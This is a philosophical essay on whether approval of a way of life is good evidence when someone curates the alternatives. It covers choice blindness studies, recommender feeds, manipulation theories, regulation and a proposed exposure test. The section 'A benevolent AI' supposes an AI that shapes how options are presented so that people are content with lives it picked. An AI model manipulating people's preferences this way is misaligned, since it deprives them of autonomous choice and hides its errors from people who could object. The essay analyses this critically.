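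These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured such rates for a real curator. But approval can change while the thing people approve of stays the same. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated a chatbot more highly if they had asked for one. A curator who lets people pick from a menu may likewise gain approval just because people got what they picked.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people judge their lives by comparison. Someone in constant pain, or afraid of her husband, doesn't need to hear about other lives to know that something is wrong. A curator would find it hard to get 90% approval for a life that hurts. Approval is easier to get for a life that is bad because something is missing. A woman with a gift for mathematics who guts fish, and has never met a professional mathematician, may feel content. She would learn what she lacks only if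 she encountered the alternative.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Most people who approve of their lives can say why, but experiments on *choice blindness* cast doubt on whether good reasons show that the approval is sound. In these experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for an option she rejected, then ask her to explain why she chose it. In the first one, people looked at photographs of two women and picked the face they found more attractive. They were then given the photograph they had picked, except in three of 15 trials, when a card trick gave them the other one. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

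Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles and others current disputes, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a glued slip of paper had come off it, leaving their ratings of two statements next to versions that meant the opposite.

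Participants accepted just over half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters read the explanations without knowing the original answers and agreed that 53% of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of what they had first said. Participants noticed reversals more often when they had stronger opinions on the statement, but they still missed 31% when their rating was at the very end of the scale.

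In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI-written answers, a task developers use to collect judgements for tuning assistants. The study swapped the chosen answer for the rejected one 200 times, and participants detected 9% of the swaps. One participant had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

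However, people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two computer versions of the experiment, with 64 people in total. Participants immediately reported 56% of swaps of colour photographs and 60% of swaps of faces. When the researchers explained the trick and asked which pairs they thought had been swapped, participants identified 83% of the unreported photograph swaps, but only 29% of the unreported face swaps. Their pupils had also widened after swaps they didn't report. Some said they had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, or that the mismatch was part of the experiment.

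Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report. Some of the later answers may have been guesses or inferences, and the results may not carry over fully to card tricks. In Wu's study, too, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The original figures therefore probably overstate how blind people are to their own choices. But some people who had noticed a swap still gave reasons for a choice they knew they had not made, which also casts doubt on stated reasons as evidence.

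Studies disagree on whether the swaps change what people think afterwards. In Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces, and the researchers later altered three of the ratings by three points. Participants missed about 41% of the changes, but when asked soon afterwards for their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of trials. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that, seconds after a swap, people like the option they rejected more than they did before. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about their own survey answers made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for a moment.

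Anyone would notice if their way of life were swapped for a very different one. The experiments also concern choices made minutes earlier, often about strangers' faces, and people report swaps more often when they are confident in their choice. The experiments are more relevant to how the school leaver explains, at thirty-five, a decision she made at eighteen. She may say that she compared the town with the city and preferred the quiet. That may be true, or she may have stayed without really choosing to and come up with the reason later, and she would probably sound equally sincere in both cases.

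### A society that its members prefer

People could defend a whole society by pointing to its members' approval. In a hypothetical society some decades from now, AI systems do most of the work, and people spend their days with AI companions and films generated for them. Every five years, an AI system shows each adult a dozen other ways of life, from farming to religious orders, and offers help with moving. Ninety-five per cent prefer to stay. A defender could say that the members know the alternatives and have chosen this society, which sounds close to Mill's test.

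A critic can accept all of this and still ask what share would have preferred to stay even if the society had been bad for them. Their preference is good evidence if that share is 30%, but nearly worthless if it is 90%. The survey does not show which is right.

Asking more people would not help much. A random sample of 1,000 would already measure the approval rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 95% from 90%. But to interpret the result, the critic would have to know that this system produces 90% approval for a bad society, which nobody is likely to know. Under ordinary conditions, the approval rates for good and bad societies are 60 points apart, so a rough idea of them is enough. The members' verdicts also share a source of error, because the same system chose the dozen alternatives for everyone.

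What people do can be poor evidence of what they approve of, though the defender might turn to it instead of what they say, as economists often do. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helps to create or narrow. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) similarly describes late-night video and passive scrolling as momentary choices shaped by systems built to make money from such choices. In an experiment recounted by Brown (2025) in *Recommended Selves*, researchers let people set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override. With no reward for doing so, 78% set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Many of these people had evidently been using their phones more than they wanted to, so their earlier use was not good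 evidence that they approved of it.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, applies this concern to a central theorem of economics. The first welfare theorem states conditions under which a competitive market reaches an outcome that nobody can improve for one person without making another worse off. It treats people's preferences as given from outside the market. Perrier instead writes a person's welfare as

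W(x, r, s)

where x is what she consumes, r is the set of rights that bear on her autonomy, and s is the institutional background, including the rules on manipulation. Perrier holds that satisfying an induced preference does not benefit a person as much as satisfying one she formed herself. The revised theorem still holds under suitable conditions, but it compares only outcomes with the same s. The imagined society could therefore pass as efficient even if everyone in it would be better off under different rules about who presents the alternatives.

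None of this shows that the society is bad. Outsiders who find it repellent have a similar problem, because they know it through portrayals that somebody selected for them. If those portrayals would have repelled them whether or not life there was good, their disapproval is no better evidence than the members' approval.

### A loving parent

All parents curate what their children encounter by choosing the town, the school and the bedtime stories, and they speak warmly of some ways of life and disapprovingly of others. If curation were enough to discredit approval, nobody's approval would count. Even the 90% and 30% in the first row of the table are figures for people whom parents, teachers and friends have influenced.

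The objection shows that everyone's approval has a history, but approval is far more informative after some histories than others. A loving parent who sees that her son is miserable on the boats usually starts talking about other work, so his experience affects what he hears next. He also meets children from other families, whose parents had different favourites. The result might resemble the second row of the table, where people approve somewhat too readily but their objections are still strong evidence. A parent who kept him away from other families and treated every doubt as disloyalty would move him towards the last row.

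A related objection is that the origin of a value cannot refute it, just as a proof of Pythagoras's theorem is sound even if a pupil learned it from a bully. The school leaver's reason for staying, that she can look after her mother, is good even if she first read it in the council's guide, because anyone can check whether her mother needs help. It is still good if she thought of it only afterwards, as people do in choice blindness experiments. Showing that her approval was manufactured removes only the weight that the approval itself adds to such reasons.

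### Brave New World

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), technicians alter embryos and condition children to love the work the World State assigns them. Adults have plenty of sex, entertainment and a pleasant drug called soma. Lenina, a contented citizen, sees an alternative when she visits a reservation in New Mexico where people still marry, give birth and grow old. She finds it disgusting and takes soma to forget it.

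Her preference for home is almost no evidence of whether life there is good, because the state conditions factory hands and administrators alike to prefer their own lot and could have made them prefer almost any other. This goes beyond manufactured endorsement, since the state changes the people themselves as well as what they see, but approval loses its value as evidence in both cases.

The evidential argument removes a reason for thinking Lenina's life is good without giving a reason to think it is bad. She is healthy, busy and seldom unhappy. If a good life is one that feels good while a person is living it, hers may well qualify, whatever produced the feeling. Someone who thinks she is missing love or truth has to argue that these matter, and pointing out that her approval was conditioned doesn't show that they do.

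Mustapha Mond, who helps to rule the World State, defends it with a better argument than its citizens' approval. He describes an experiment in which 22,000 members of the highest caste had Cyprus to themselves. They fell into civil war, and the survivors asked the state to take charge again. This is at least an experiment in living, but the state had already conditioned all the participants, so it cannot show how people with another upbringing would have managed.

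### A benevolent AI

A curator may also be right. Suppose a benevolent AI chooses a way of life for each of 1,000 people and presents the alternatives so that they will be content with its choice. It picks a good life for 900 of them. If 95% of people with good lives and 90% of those with bad ones approve, a person's approval raises the chance that her life is good from 90% to 90.5%. Observers can reasonably be confident that her life is good, but nearly all because of the AI's record of choosing good lives. They need to establish that record without relying on the same people's approval.

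If 70 of 100 people with bad lives would ordinarily object, but only ten would after an AI made them content, the AI would lose most of the complaints that could reveal its mistakes. A benevolent AI therefore has its own reason to leave people's approval alone, unless it can measure how their lives are going in some other way.

The drawback of the ordinary rates is that 90 of the 900 people with good lives would also object, compared with 45 under the AI's curation. If everyone who objected left at once, more people would leave good lives than bad ones. If the AI looked into each complaint first, or if people could easily come back, the extra complaints would do much less harm.

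It may also be unclear what counts as a mistake. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. An AI that counts 900 good lives already assumes an answer to the second question. If the 1,000 people would have answered it differently, the AI's curation would also hide their disagreement.

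### Manipulation without a manipulator

The argument about evidence does not require wrongdoing, since a mountain range can limit what a village hears about other ways of life, just as a council can. Philosophers who think such influence can also wrong people disagree about what the wrong consists of.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They think it can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. Their definition covers a council that secretly slants its guide to play on homesickness, but seems to exclude one that prints its aim on the cover, although persuasion can work even on people who understand the method.

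*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) also describes accounts that focus on the influencer's mind. For Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals that the manipulator thinks should govern them. On his account, a council that sincerely believes its slanted guide is fair would not be manipulating anyone. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of steering others too much, in the wrong ways or towards the wrong ends. She calls the opposite vice, influencing others too little, isolationism. On her view, even a sincere council might be at fault if it did not trust young people to decide for themselves.

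Both accounts are hard to apply to a feed that nobody designed to keep people in the town. Suppose a recommender system learns that people like the school leaver watch for longer when it shows them films of the harbour and of lonely people in cities, and she stays as a result. No employee planned this, and it is contentious to say that an algorithm intends anything. Graff adds that companies control their public statements so carefully that these are poor evidence of what the companies intend.

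Jessica Pepp and colleagues drop the requirement of intention and propose that an influence can be manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to affect people in the way it does. The feed meets this condition if it shows the films because such films have kept people watching, though it selects for watching, not for staying in town. A friend who happens to suggest a concert when someone is feeling low does not meet it, because he would have suggested it anyway. Graff thinks this proposal is a step forward but objects that it is often impossible to explain why a large neural network produced a particular output.

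Graff therefore proposes treating the wrong as a kind of negligence. Influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos is at fault even if nobody can prove that the asbestos made a particular tenant ill. The company that runs the feed could be at fault in the same way, whatever its staff intended.

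Graff says that an autonomous person can act for good reasons, and that her decisions fit her wider commitments and plans. In the paper's main example, Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Her feed shows her photographs of friends at parties until she feels she is missing out, and then shows her an advertisement for a concert. Going to one concert does no harm, but if this happens most evenings, she may give up French and one day find she doesn't recognise the life she leads as her own. Here the feed manufactures disapproval of her quiet evenings, which is as poor evidence of their worth as manufactured approval would be, because the feed could have produced it however good those evenings were.

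Nys and Engelen object that views like this assume people would otherwise act autonomously, when accidents of environment distort their decisions all the time. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that feeds add to the ordinary risks by targeting each user's weaknesses. That is plausible for Alice but less clear for a girl in a village where 97% of what she sees is one way of life, since a feed might give her more to reason about. Graff illustrates the risks with examples and leaves a full review of the evidence to later work, so the view is better at explaining what would make a feed wrong than at identifying which feeds are at fault.

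### Recommendations and self-knowledge

A recommender system can also make people's approval more informative. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. In Brown's view, House used the recommendations to raise a question that only she could answer, rather than simply deferring to the software. Parents and friends can prompt people in a similar way; a mother might ask a son who wants to be a cancer doctor how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month.

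Such a prompt can mislead people who do not know the reason for it. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with material for conservative Muslim women. The system chose the material because of the part of London she lives in, but Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and begins to avoid her conservative relatives. An explanation that mentioned her address would have prevented the mistake. Brown therefore wants recommender systems to tell users how they resemble the "similar users" whose tastes they supposedly share, though this is not yet technically possible for the most complex systems.

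Brown also wants users to have more control over their feeds, so that what they see matches the desires they approve of on reflection. But if House had chosen everything herself, she might never have seen the playlist. *The Dilemma Between Euphoria and Freedom in Recommendation Algorithms* (Brusseau, 2025) describes a similar conflict between systems that find and reinforce a person's core preferences and systems that provoke unfamiliar interests. As a compromise, Brown suggests that the software could, for example, tell a user that she often watches what gay and bisexual people watch and ask whether she would like to see more of it.

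Relying on what users approve of on reflection is also a problem because their upbringing can shape that approval. Graff recalls a standard example in philosophy of a wife who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she was raised to. She may approve of her deference, and approve of approving of it. A feed that matched all her considered desires would show her more lives like her own. A feed that occasionally showed her a different kind of marriage would fit those desires less well, but if she still preferred her own afterwards, that preference would be better evidence that her marriage suited her.

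House's conclusion about herself deserves the same scrutiny. If a few months of such recommendations led most straight women to decide that they were bisexual, her reaching the same conclusion would be little evidence that it was true. Presumably the recommendations do not have that effect, and most viewers would just watch something else.

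## Who should select the alternatives, and which checks work

A feed that sometimes shows a wife a different kind of marriage can make her approval of her own marriage better evidence, but someone has to decide which marriages she sees. The fishing town has the same problem. If the council shouldn't write the guide for school leavers because it wants them to stay, someone else must, and nobody who could is both well informed and indifferent to the result.

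### Seven possible curators

| Curator | Interest in the choice | Knows most about | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Time spent and advertising income | What each user watches | Regulators, and users who leave |
| State | Order, taxes, births, loyalty | Jobs, schools and housing | Voters and courts, where they have power |
| Parents and community | The child's welfare and the community's survival | The child, and one way of life | Relatives, and members who leave |
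| The user, through settings or a rival feed | Her own | Her present tastes | Herself |
| Personal AI | Whatever its maker trained it to pursue | What she has told it | The user, if she notices a slant |
| Public body | Its legal duties and its budget | Depends on whom it employs | Parliament, courts and the press |
| Chance | None | Nothing | Anyone who can inspect the draw |

The people who live a way of life know it best, but most of them want it to continue. A monk can tell the school leaver what February is like in the monastery, but his advice may be biased because the monastery needs novices. Her parents know her better than any software does, but their advice may be biased too, because they would miss her if she left.

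A public body would have less at stake. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, cite a precedent from television, where European rules let governments regulate how on-screen programme guides present channels, partly so viewers can find public service broadcasters. But a public body would first have to decide what variety means. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues, in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed practitioners at three Dutch public service media organisations about this, and describe diversity as a well-known principle with an ambiguous meaning.

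A user can also let a rival feed make the selection. On the social network Bluesky, people build feeds that others can subscribe to. The nurse can therefore drop a curator she distrusts, but she picks the new one from a list of feeds that somebody also has to rank.

The nurse might prefer a personal AI that works only for her. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues that technology that arranges people's options threatens their autonomy less than technology that imitates or replaces their judgement. On this view, an AI that lays out ten ways of life for her is safer than one that picks the cooperative farm and sends off her application. The essay accepts that these categories overlap, and even an AI that only lists ten options has to judge what to leave out.

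A lottery draws impartially, but only from the list it is given. If 900 of 1,000 entries are city jobs, a fair draw will mostly produce city jobs, so whoever compiles the list makes the important choice.

Dividing the work helps with some of these problems. The monks could describe the monastery, a random draw could determine who sees the description, and outsiders could check the description and the draw.

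### Who describes the other islands

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people should sort themselves into ways of life without a planner. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people differ too much for any one community to be best for all. His utopia is a framework in which people may found, join and leave communities with very different rules, but may not force anyone into theirs. If nobody wants to live in a community, it changes or empties out, so nobody needs to know in advance which communities are good.

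This filter works only if people know where else they could go. Nozick acknowledged that in the real world finding out about other communities takes effort, and that some communities may keep their members ignorant to stop them leaving. He considered children a harder case and left it unresolved. He thought they somehow had to learn what alternatives exist, but recognized that a strict community might not want its young people to hear about a sexually free one a hundred miles away.

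In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines people spreading out over many islands, each with its own rules. A central authority keeps the peace between islands, protects the right to leave, and makes sure children learn about the other communities.

That last duty makes the authority a curator. Suppose there are 500 islands and each child gets 20 hours of lessons about them. If every island gets equal time, each gets 2.4 minutes, enough for little more than its location. If the lessons cover 20 islands properly, someone has to choose which 480 to leave out. The authority may also prefer islands that pay their dues and start no quarrels. If it describes those islands warmly, children will move there, and the islands' growth will look like proof that people prefer them. Nozick's filter would then select the islands that the authority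 had favoured in the lessons.

Residents could write their own island's entry, but they would use it to advertise. Former residents would correct some of that, although those who left angry may be the most eager to write. If residents and former residents each wrote half of an entry, and a random draw decided which entries a child studied, the authority would have less room to steer children's choices, but it would still have to decide what counts as an island.

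Some parents would object to any such lesson. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about age fourteen. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the court should have asked what the children wanted.

### Controls in the user's hands

Many TikTok users complain that the app keeps showing them things they have tried to get rid of. Recent reports that it responds weakly to negative feedback are based on *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), but the study's results are more favourable to the app's controls than those reports suggest.

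The researchers ran automated accounts on simulated Android phones. Each account searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking videos soon made up 44.5% of one account's feed, compared with 8.5% of the feed of an account that skipped everything. The researchers then copied an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could treat accounts with identical histories differently.

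In a first test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was about the same as for an account with no history, so the button worked, at least for accounts that pressed it every time. Users may not find it, though, because it appears only in the share menu or after a long press.

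The researchers also tested for "relapse". After 200 videos of signalling disinterest, some accounts went back to watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. The researchers counted it as a relapse if the accounts that had gone back then got significantly more videos on the topic.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
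| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Every account in the relapse test had started watching again, so the feed may just have been responding to that. Someone trying to give up betting would want the earlier rejection to count for more than one evening's lapse. But the study doesn't show whether a topic comes back when a user only stops complaining about it. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that real users have several interests and are less persistent than software.

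Even a perfect "Not Interested" button can only remove things. The nurse can use it to get rid of the penthouses, but not to ask for a farm she has never heard of. The button also filters by topic, so a man who rejects cooking videos may lose the only films he gets about life in a monastery kitchen.

Switching off personalisation altogether is another option, but few people seem to want it. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries in which only one in five said they would turn it off. A feed limited to friends and followed accounts can also be narrower than the one it replaces. The gay boy in the village would go back to seeing his neighbours, and a long-standing user would still see the accounts the algorithm had led her to follow, as in the experiment on X.

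### Ranking for diversity

Engineers can instead build variety into the ranking. Helberger and her co-authors use *exposure diversity* to mean variety in what people select, as opposed to what is available, and argue that designers must first decide what the variety is for. The aim might be to help individuals find what suits them, to improve public debate by bringing opposing views together, or to challenge dominant views by giving marginal ones more prominence. A feed built around the nurse's own interests might add midwifery and the island post. One designed for debate would show people who left the town answering people who stayed. One designed to challenge dominant views might give a tenth of its space to communes, even if she had shown no interest in them.

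Helberger and colleagues expect companies to serve the individual aim, because variety keeps users from getting bored. They see less commercial reason for them to promote marginal views and suggest that public service media could do so.

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, turned such aims into five measures for news:

- *Calibration* compares the topics or difficulty of the recommendations with those of the user's earlier reading.
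- *Fragmentation* compares the news events that different users see.
- *Activation* compares how emotional the recommended articles and the available ones are.
- *Representation* compares how often political viewpoints appear in each.
- *Alternative voices* does the same for people from minorities and everyone else.

Each measure is a distance between two distributions, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. An item's weight is 1 divided by its rank, so items higher on the page count for more. In a list of ten, a film about the farm has 34% of the total weight in first place and 3.4% in tenth, so the measures would expose a curator who always put it last.

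An auditor who sees only the distance score can't tell whether a feed underrepresents or overrepresents a way of life. If 20% of the available films show religious communities, a feed that cuts them to 2% scores 0.26, and so does a feed that raises them to 49%. The measure also treats all categories as equally different, so a change from one city office job to another counts as much as a change from an office to a monastery.

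Most of the difficulty lies in labelling the items. To measure alternative voices, Vrijenhoek and colleagues used software that classed a named person as a minority voice if it couldn't link the name to a Wikipedia page. That rule would count an unknown banker as a minority voice but not a well-known campaigner for a small minority. The researchers call their labelling an imperfect approximation and had no correct labels to check it against. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) reports that the most-used public datasets mainly record short-term interests and lack much of the information that such systems need.

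The five measures also capture little of how an article portrays its subject. A feed could include the same share of farming stories as the available supply and still select those in which the farmer goes bankrupt. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) tries to include this framing in the measurement. Still, comparing a feed with the available supply would not show that a way of life is missing if nobody has filmed it.

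Showing people more variety may not lead them to look at more variety. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of records from a news app with 1,583 user profiles. Among the 251 users with enough data, clicks were more concentrated in a few categories than recommendations were, even after adjusting for the larger number of recommendations. The gap was 0.082 on an index that adds up the squared share of each category, which is about the difference between recommendations spread evenly over four categories and clicks spread evenly over three.

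Only 11.29% of clicks went to articles in that day's logged list of recommendations, and many came through headlines, search or other parts of the app. Park could not see whether users had looked at the whole list or read what they opened. But a regulator who checked only the recommendations would have missed most of what these users chose.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Rules about variety apply to the menu. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose rules about what the menu does to the person. They argue that people form their preferences partly through using AI systems, so a system can't be judged only by how well it satisfies those preferences. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs change over time in response to what the system does and how it presents things. The system may try to improve her well-being only within five constraints.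 It should not

- set her short-term wants against her deeper values,
- lead her to a life that she rejects when she looks back,
- shift her preferences too far or too fast,
- make her factual beliefs less accurate, or
- close off her options while it is unsure what she wants.

Under the rule about looking back, the standard for a life is the preferences the person has at the end. A system could therefore pass easily by making people content with whatever it had chosen for them, unless another constraint prevented this.

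The limit on influence is meant to do that. If θₜ stands for the preferences she can be expected to have at time t with the system, and θₜ⁰ for those she would have under some baseline, the rule is

Σ d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ B, and d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ δ at every t

where d is a measure of distance and B and δ are limits that someone has to set. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but it restricts how far apart the two sets of preferences may be at any moment. A sudden change is as acceptable as a gradual one if it is small enough.

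The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline for a girl in a strict village is the life she would want without a feed, then a feed that makes her want to go to sea uses up its allowance quickly, while one that confirms what her relatives say uses almost none. The paper notes that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, but doesn't say who should choose a better one.

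The rule about accurate beliefs also has a gap, because it requires only that errors do not grow on average. In the earlier persuasion example, school leavers estimated whether staying suited them, and the council's portrayals lowered the average squared error of those estimates from 0.21 to 0.15. The council would therefore comply with the rule, although 30 people stayed in a life that didn't suit them.

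Keeping options open is the most useful of the five ideas because it doesn't depend on knowing which life is best. However, the rule would count against taking religious vows and having children, which people value partly because they are hard to undo. *Constructive Alignment* contains no experiments and leaves the measures, limits and baseline to later work.

### What the law covers

The European Union's Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules on feeds. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, though that version need not be the default. These companies must also assess the risks their systems pose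 to fundamental rights, public debate and minors, and pay for independent audits.

These rules affect the selection of ways of life only indirectly. A platform can truthfully explain that it ranks by predicted watching time, and the nurse will still not know that she never sees farms. A feed without profiling needs some other order, such as popularity, which would show everybody the lives that are already prominent. The risk assessments could treat a narrow range of portrayed lives as a risk, but the act doesn't name it as one.

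Narrow definitions can also leave out much of what young people see. The act bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but it counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) studied three pairs of TikTok accounts, each made up of a minor and an adult with the same interests. Over ten days they collected 7,095 videos, 1,346 of which contained some form of advertising. TikTok showed the minors few advertisements of the kind the act covers, and the researchers found no sign that it had tailored these to the accounts. But videos in which influencers or brands promoted products outside TikTok's advertising system closely matched the minors' interests, especially when they were unlabelled. Three pairs is a small sample. Still, the ban doesn't cover these videos, and influencers often advertise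 a product by showing the life that is supposed to go with it.

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An AI guide that played on school leavers' homesickness to persuade them to stay might meet the first two conditions. The third would be hard to prove for a woman who says at thirty-five that she is glad she stayed, so the ban is harder to apply when the manipulation has worked well.

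The EU also plans a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design, unfair personalisation and misleading influencer marketing. The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties yet.

China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the labels that describe them. They must also promote "mainstream" values and display suitable material in prominent places, such as home pages and lists of popular searches. Users who switch off personalisation still see this material on the home page. Under these rules, the state decides which values and lives a feed should make prominent, a question that none of the other laws addresses directly.

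In September 2026, Australia proposed making platforms let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. eNCA reported that the plan, called "my feed, my way", would offer a feed of updates from friends, family and followed pages, and that companies could be fined for failing to protect young users from harmful content. The plan would let people refuse the algorithm's selection, but it wouldn't require anyone to show them ways of life from outside their circle.

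### One curator or many

An assistant that advises everybody also spreads its mistakes to everybody. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such mistakes can also reinforce themselves. For example, some school leavers might suspect that most people who move to the city regret it, and say so to an assistant. If its developers train the next version on such conversations, it might pass the idea on to thousands of others. They would take this as independent confirmation of something they half believed and repeat it with more confidence, although nobody had learned anything new about the city.

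In the paper's model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate some quantity, such as the share of leavers who regret going. Let λ₁ be how far the AI trusts each person's reported belief and λ₂ how far each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as one's own belief. If

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

the group settles on a false answer, even though its members keep collecting accurate evidence. With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust are above 0.1. With a million, 0.001 would be enough, although Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each person tends to fall as groups grow.

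They also ran simulations in which 100 software agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that drew its views from theirs. On all four topics, the agents moved towards one extreme. The same small language model played every agent and the authority, which may have made agreement easier.

The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with versions of ChatGPT and measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. On the main measure, variety turned downwards each time one of three new model versions replaced an older one. But over the whole period, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked the most active users and found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred.

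The paper warns that personalising models would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But its own formula implies that the small ones are harder to get stuck in. One person and one AI get stuck only if the product of their trust in each other exceeds 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. That might be true of a lonely user and a devoted AI companion, but probably not of the nurse asking about midwifery.

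Having many curators also makes it less likely that a way of life disappears from view. If a town has only one curator, with a 20% chance of overlooking the cooperative farm, there is the same chance that nobody in the town hears of it. With ten curators who make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them overlook it is about one in ten million, and anyone who hears of it can tell the neighbours. If all ten rely on the same language model, the chance could go back up to 20%. Having ten brands is therefore not much of a safeguard, and a regulator would need to know which underlying systems the services share.

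One advantage of a single curator is that everyone sees the same selection and can argue about it. Independent curators could keep some of this advantage by publishing what they show, so that people can compare their selections.

### An exposure test

The members of the AI-run society described earlier could not use any of these checks to determine how meaningful their 95% approval is. A test could be designed for that purpose, and the fishing town could try it on a smaller scale.

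Anyone could nominate a way of life for a public register. Each participant would be assigned four by lot, and the order and wording in which she encounters them would also be drawn by lot. The people who live each life would elect its advocates, and those who have left it would elect one too, since members might prefer a flattering account. Every life would get the same budget. Participants would then spend a month in each of two communities, at a time of year drawn by lot, so that no community could take all its visitors in its best season, such as June for the boats. Auditors from outside the town would run the draws, keep the records and publish the results whether or not the council approved of them.

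Because the draws are random, the auditors could compare groups of participants to measure how much the order, wording, advocates and other lives in the draw influenced their choices.

The register should also contain a life that almost everybody agrees is bad, such as working off a debt in a locked factory. It would get an advocate and a film like any other, but nobody would be sent there. If 40% of participants said they would accept it, the procedure could evidently persuade people to accept almost any life, and their approval of other lives would mean little. The result would give a rough estimate of how often people approve of a bad life, which a critic of the AI-run society lacks. The test would be less useful for lives that are bad only because something is missing, since their faults are harder to see.

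The test would be expensive. It would need about 385 people per wording, or 770 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of wording that moves the share who stay from 50% to 60%. The fishing town has about 100 school leavers a year, so eight such towns would have to take part. If each month away costs £2,000 per person, two months for all 770 would cost about £3.1 million, not counting films, auditors and lost wages. Small communities would also struggle to host so many visitors. A monastery that can take ten guests a month would need more than six years to receive all 770, and the visits might change the way of life they had come to see.

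A month is also a short trial of a life that may last forty years. A visitor learns about the cold and the food, but not what it is like to grow old there. The draws could not undo the effects of eighteen years in the town, or include a way of life that nobody had nominated.

One objection is that it is paternalistic to offer alternatives to contented people who haven't asked for them. Helberger and colleagues describe a view of liberty as freedom from interference, which implies that a recommender should not add variety to someone's feed against her wishes. They reply that people also need good options to choose from, and that openly prompting someone to think differs from steering her without her knowledge. That justifies offering a fisherman a month elsewhere, but not making him go. He may have good reasons to refuse, such as a sick mother or the fear of coming home dissatisfied with a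 life he can't afford to leave.

If participation is voluntary, the results cover only those who volunteer. Suppose 400 of 1,000 adults take part and 300 of them still prefer their own way of life. That is fairly good evidence about the 400. The other 600 may have refused because they are happy, or because their neighbours would have treated taking part as a betrayal, and the results don't show which.

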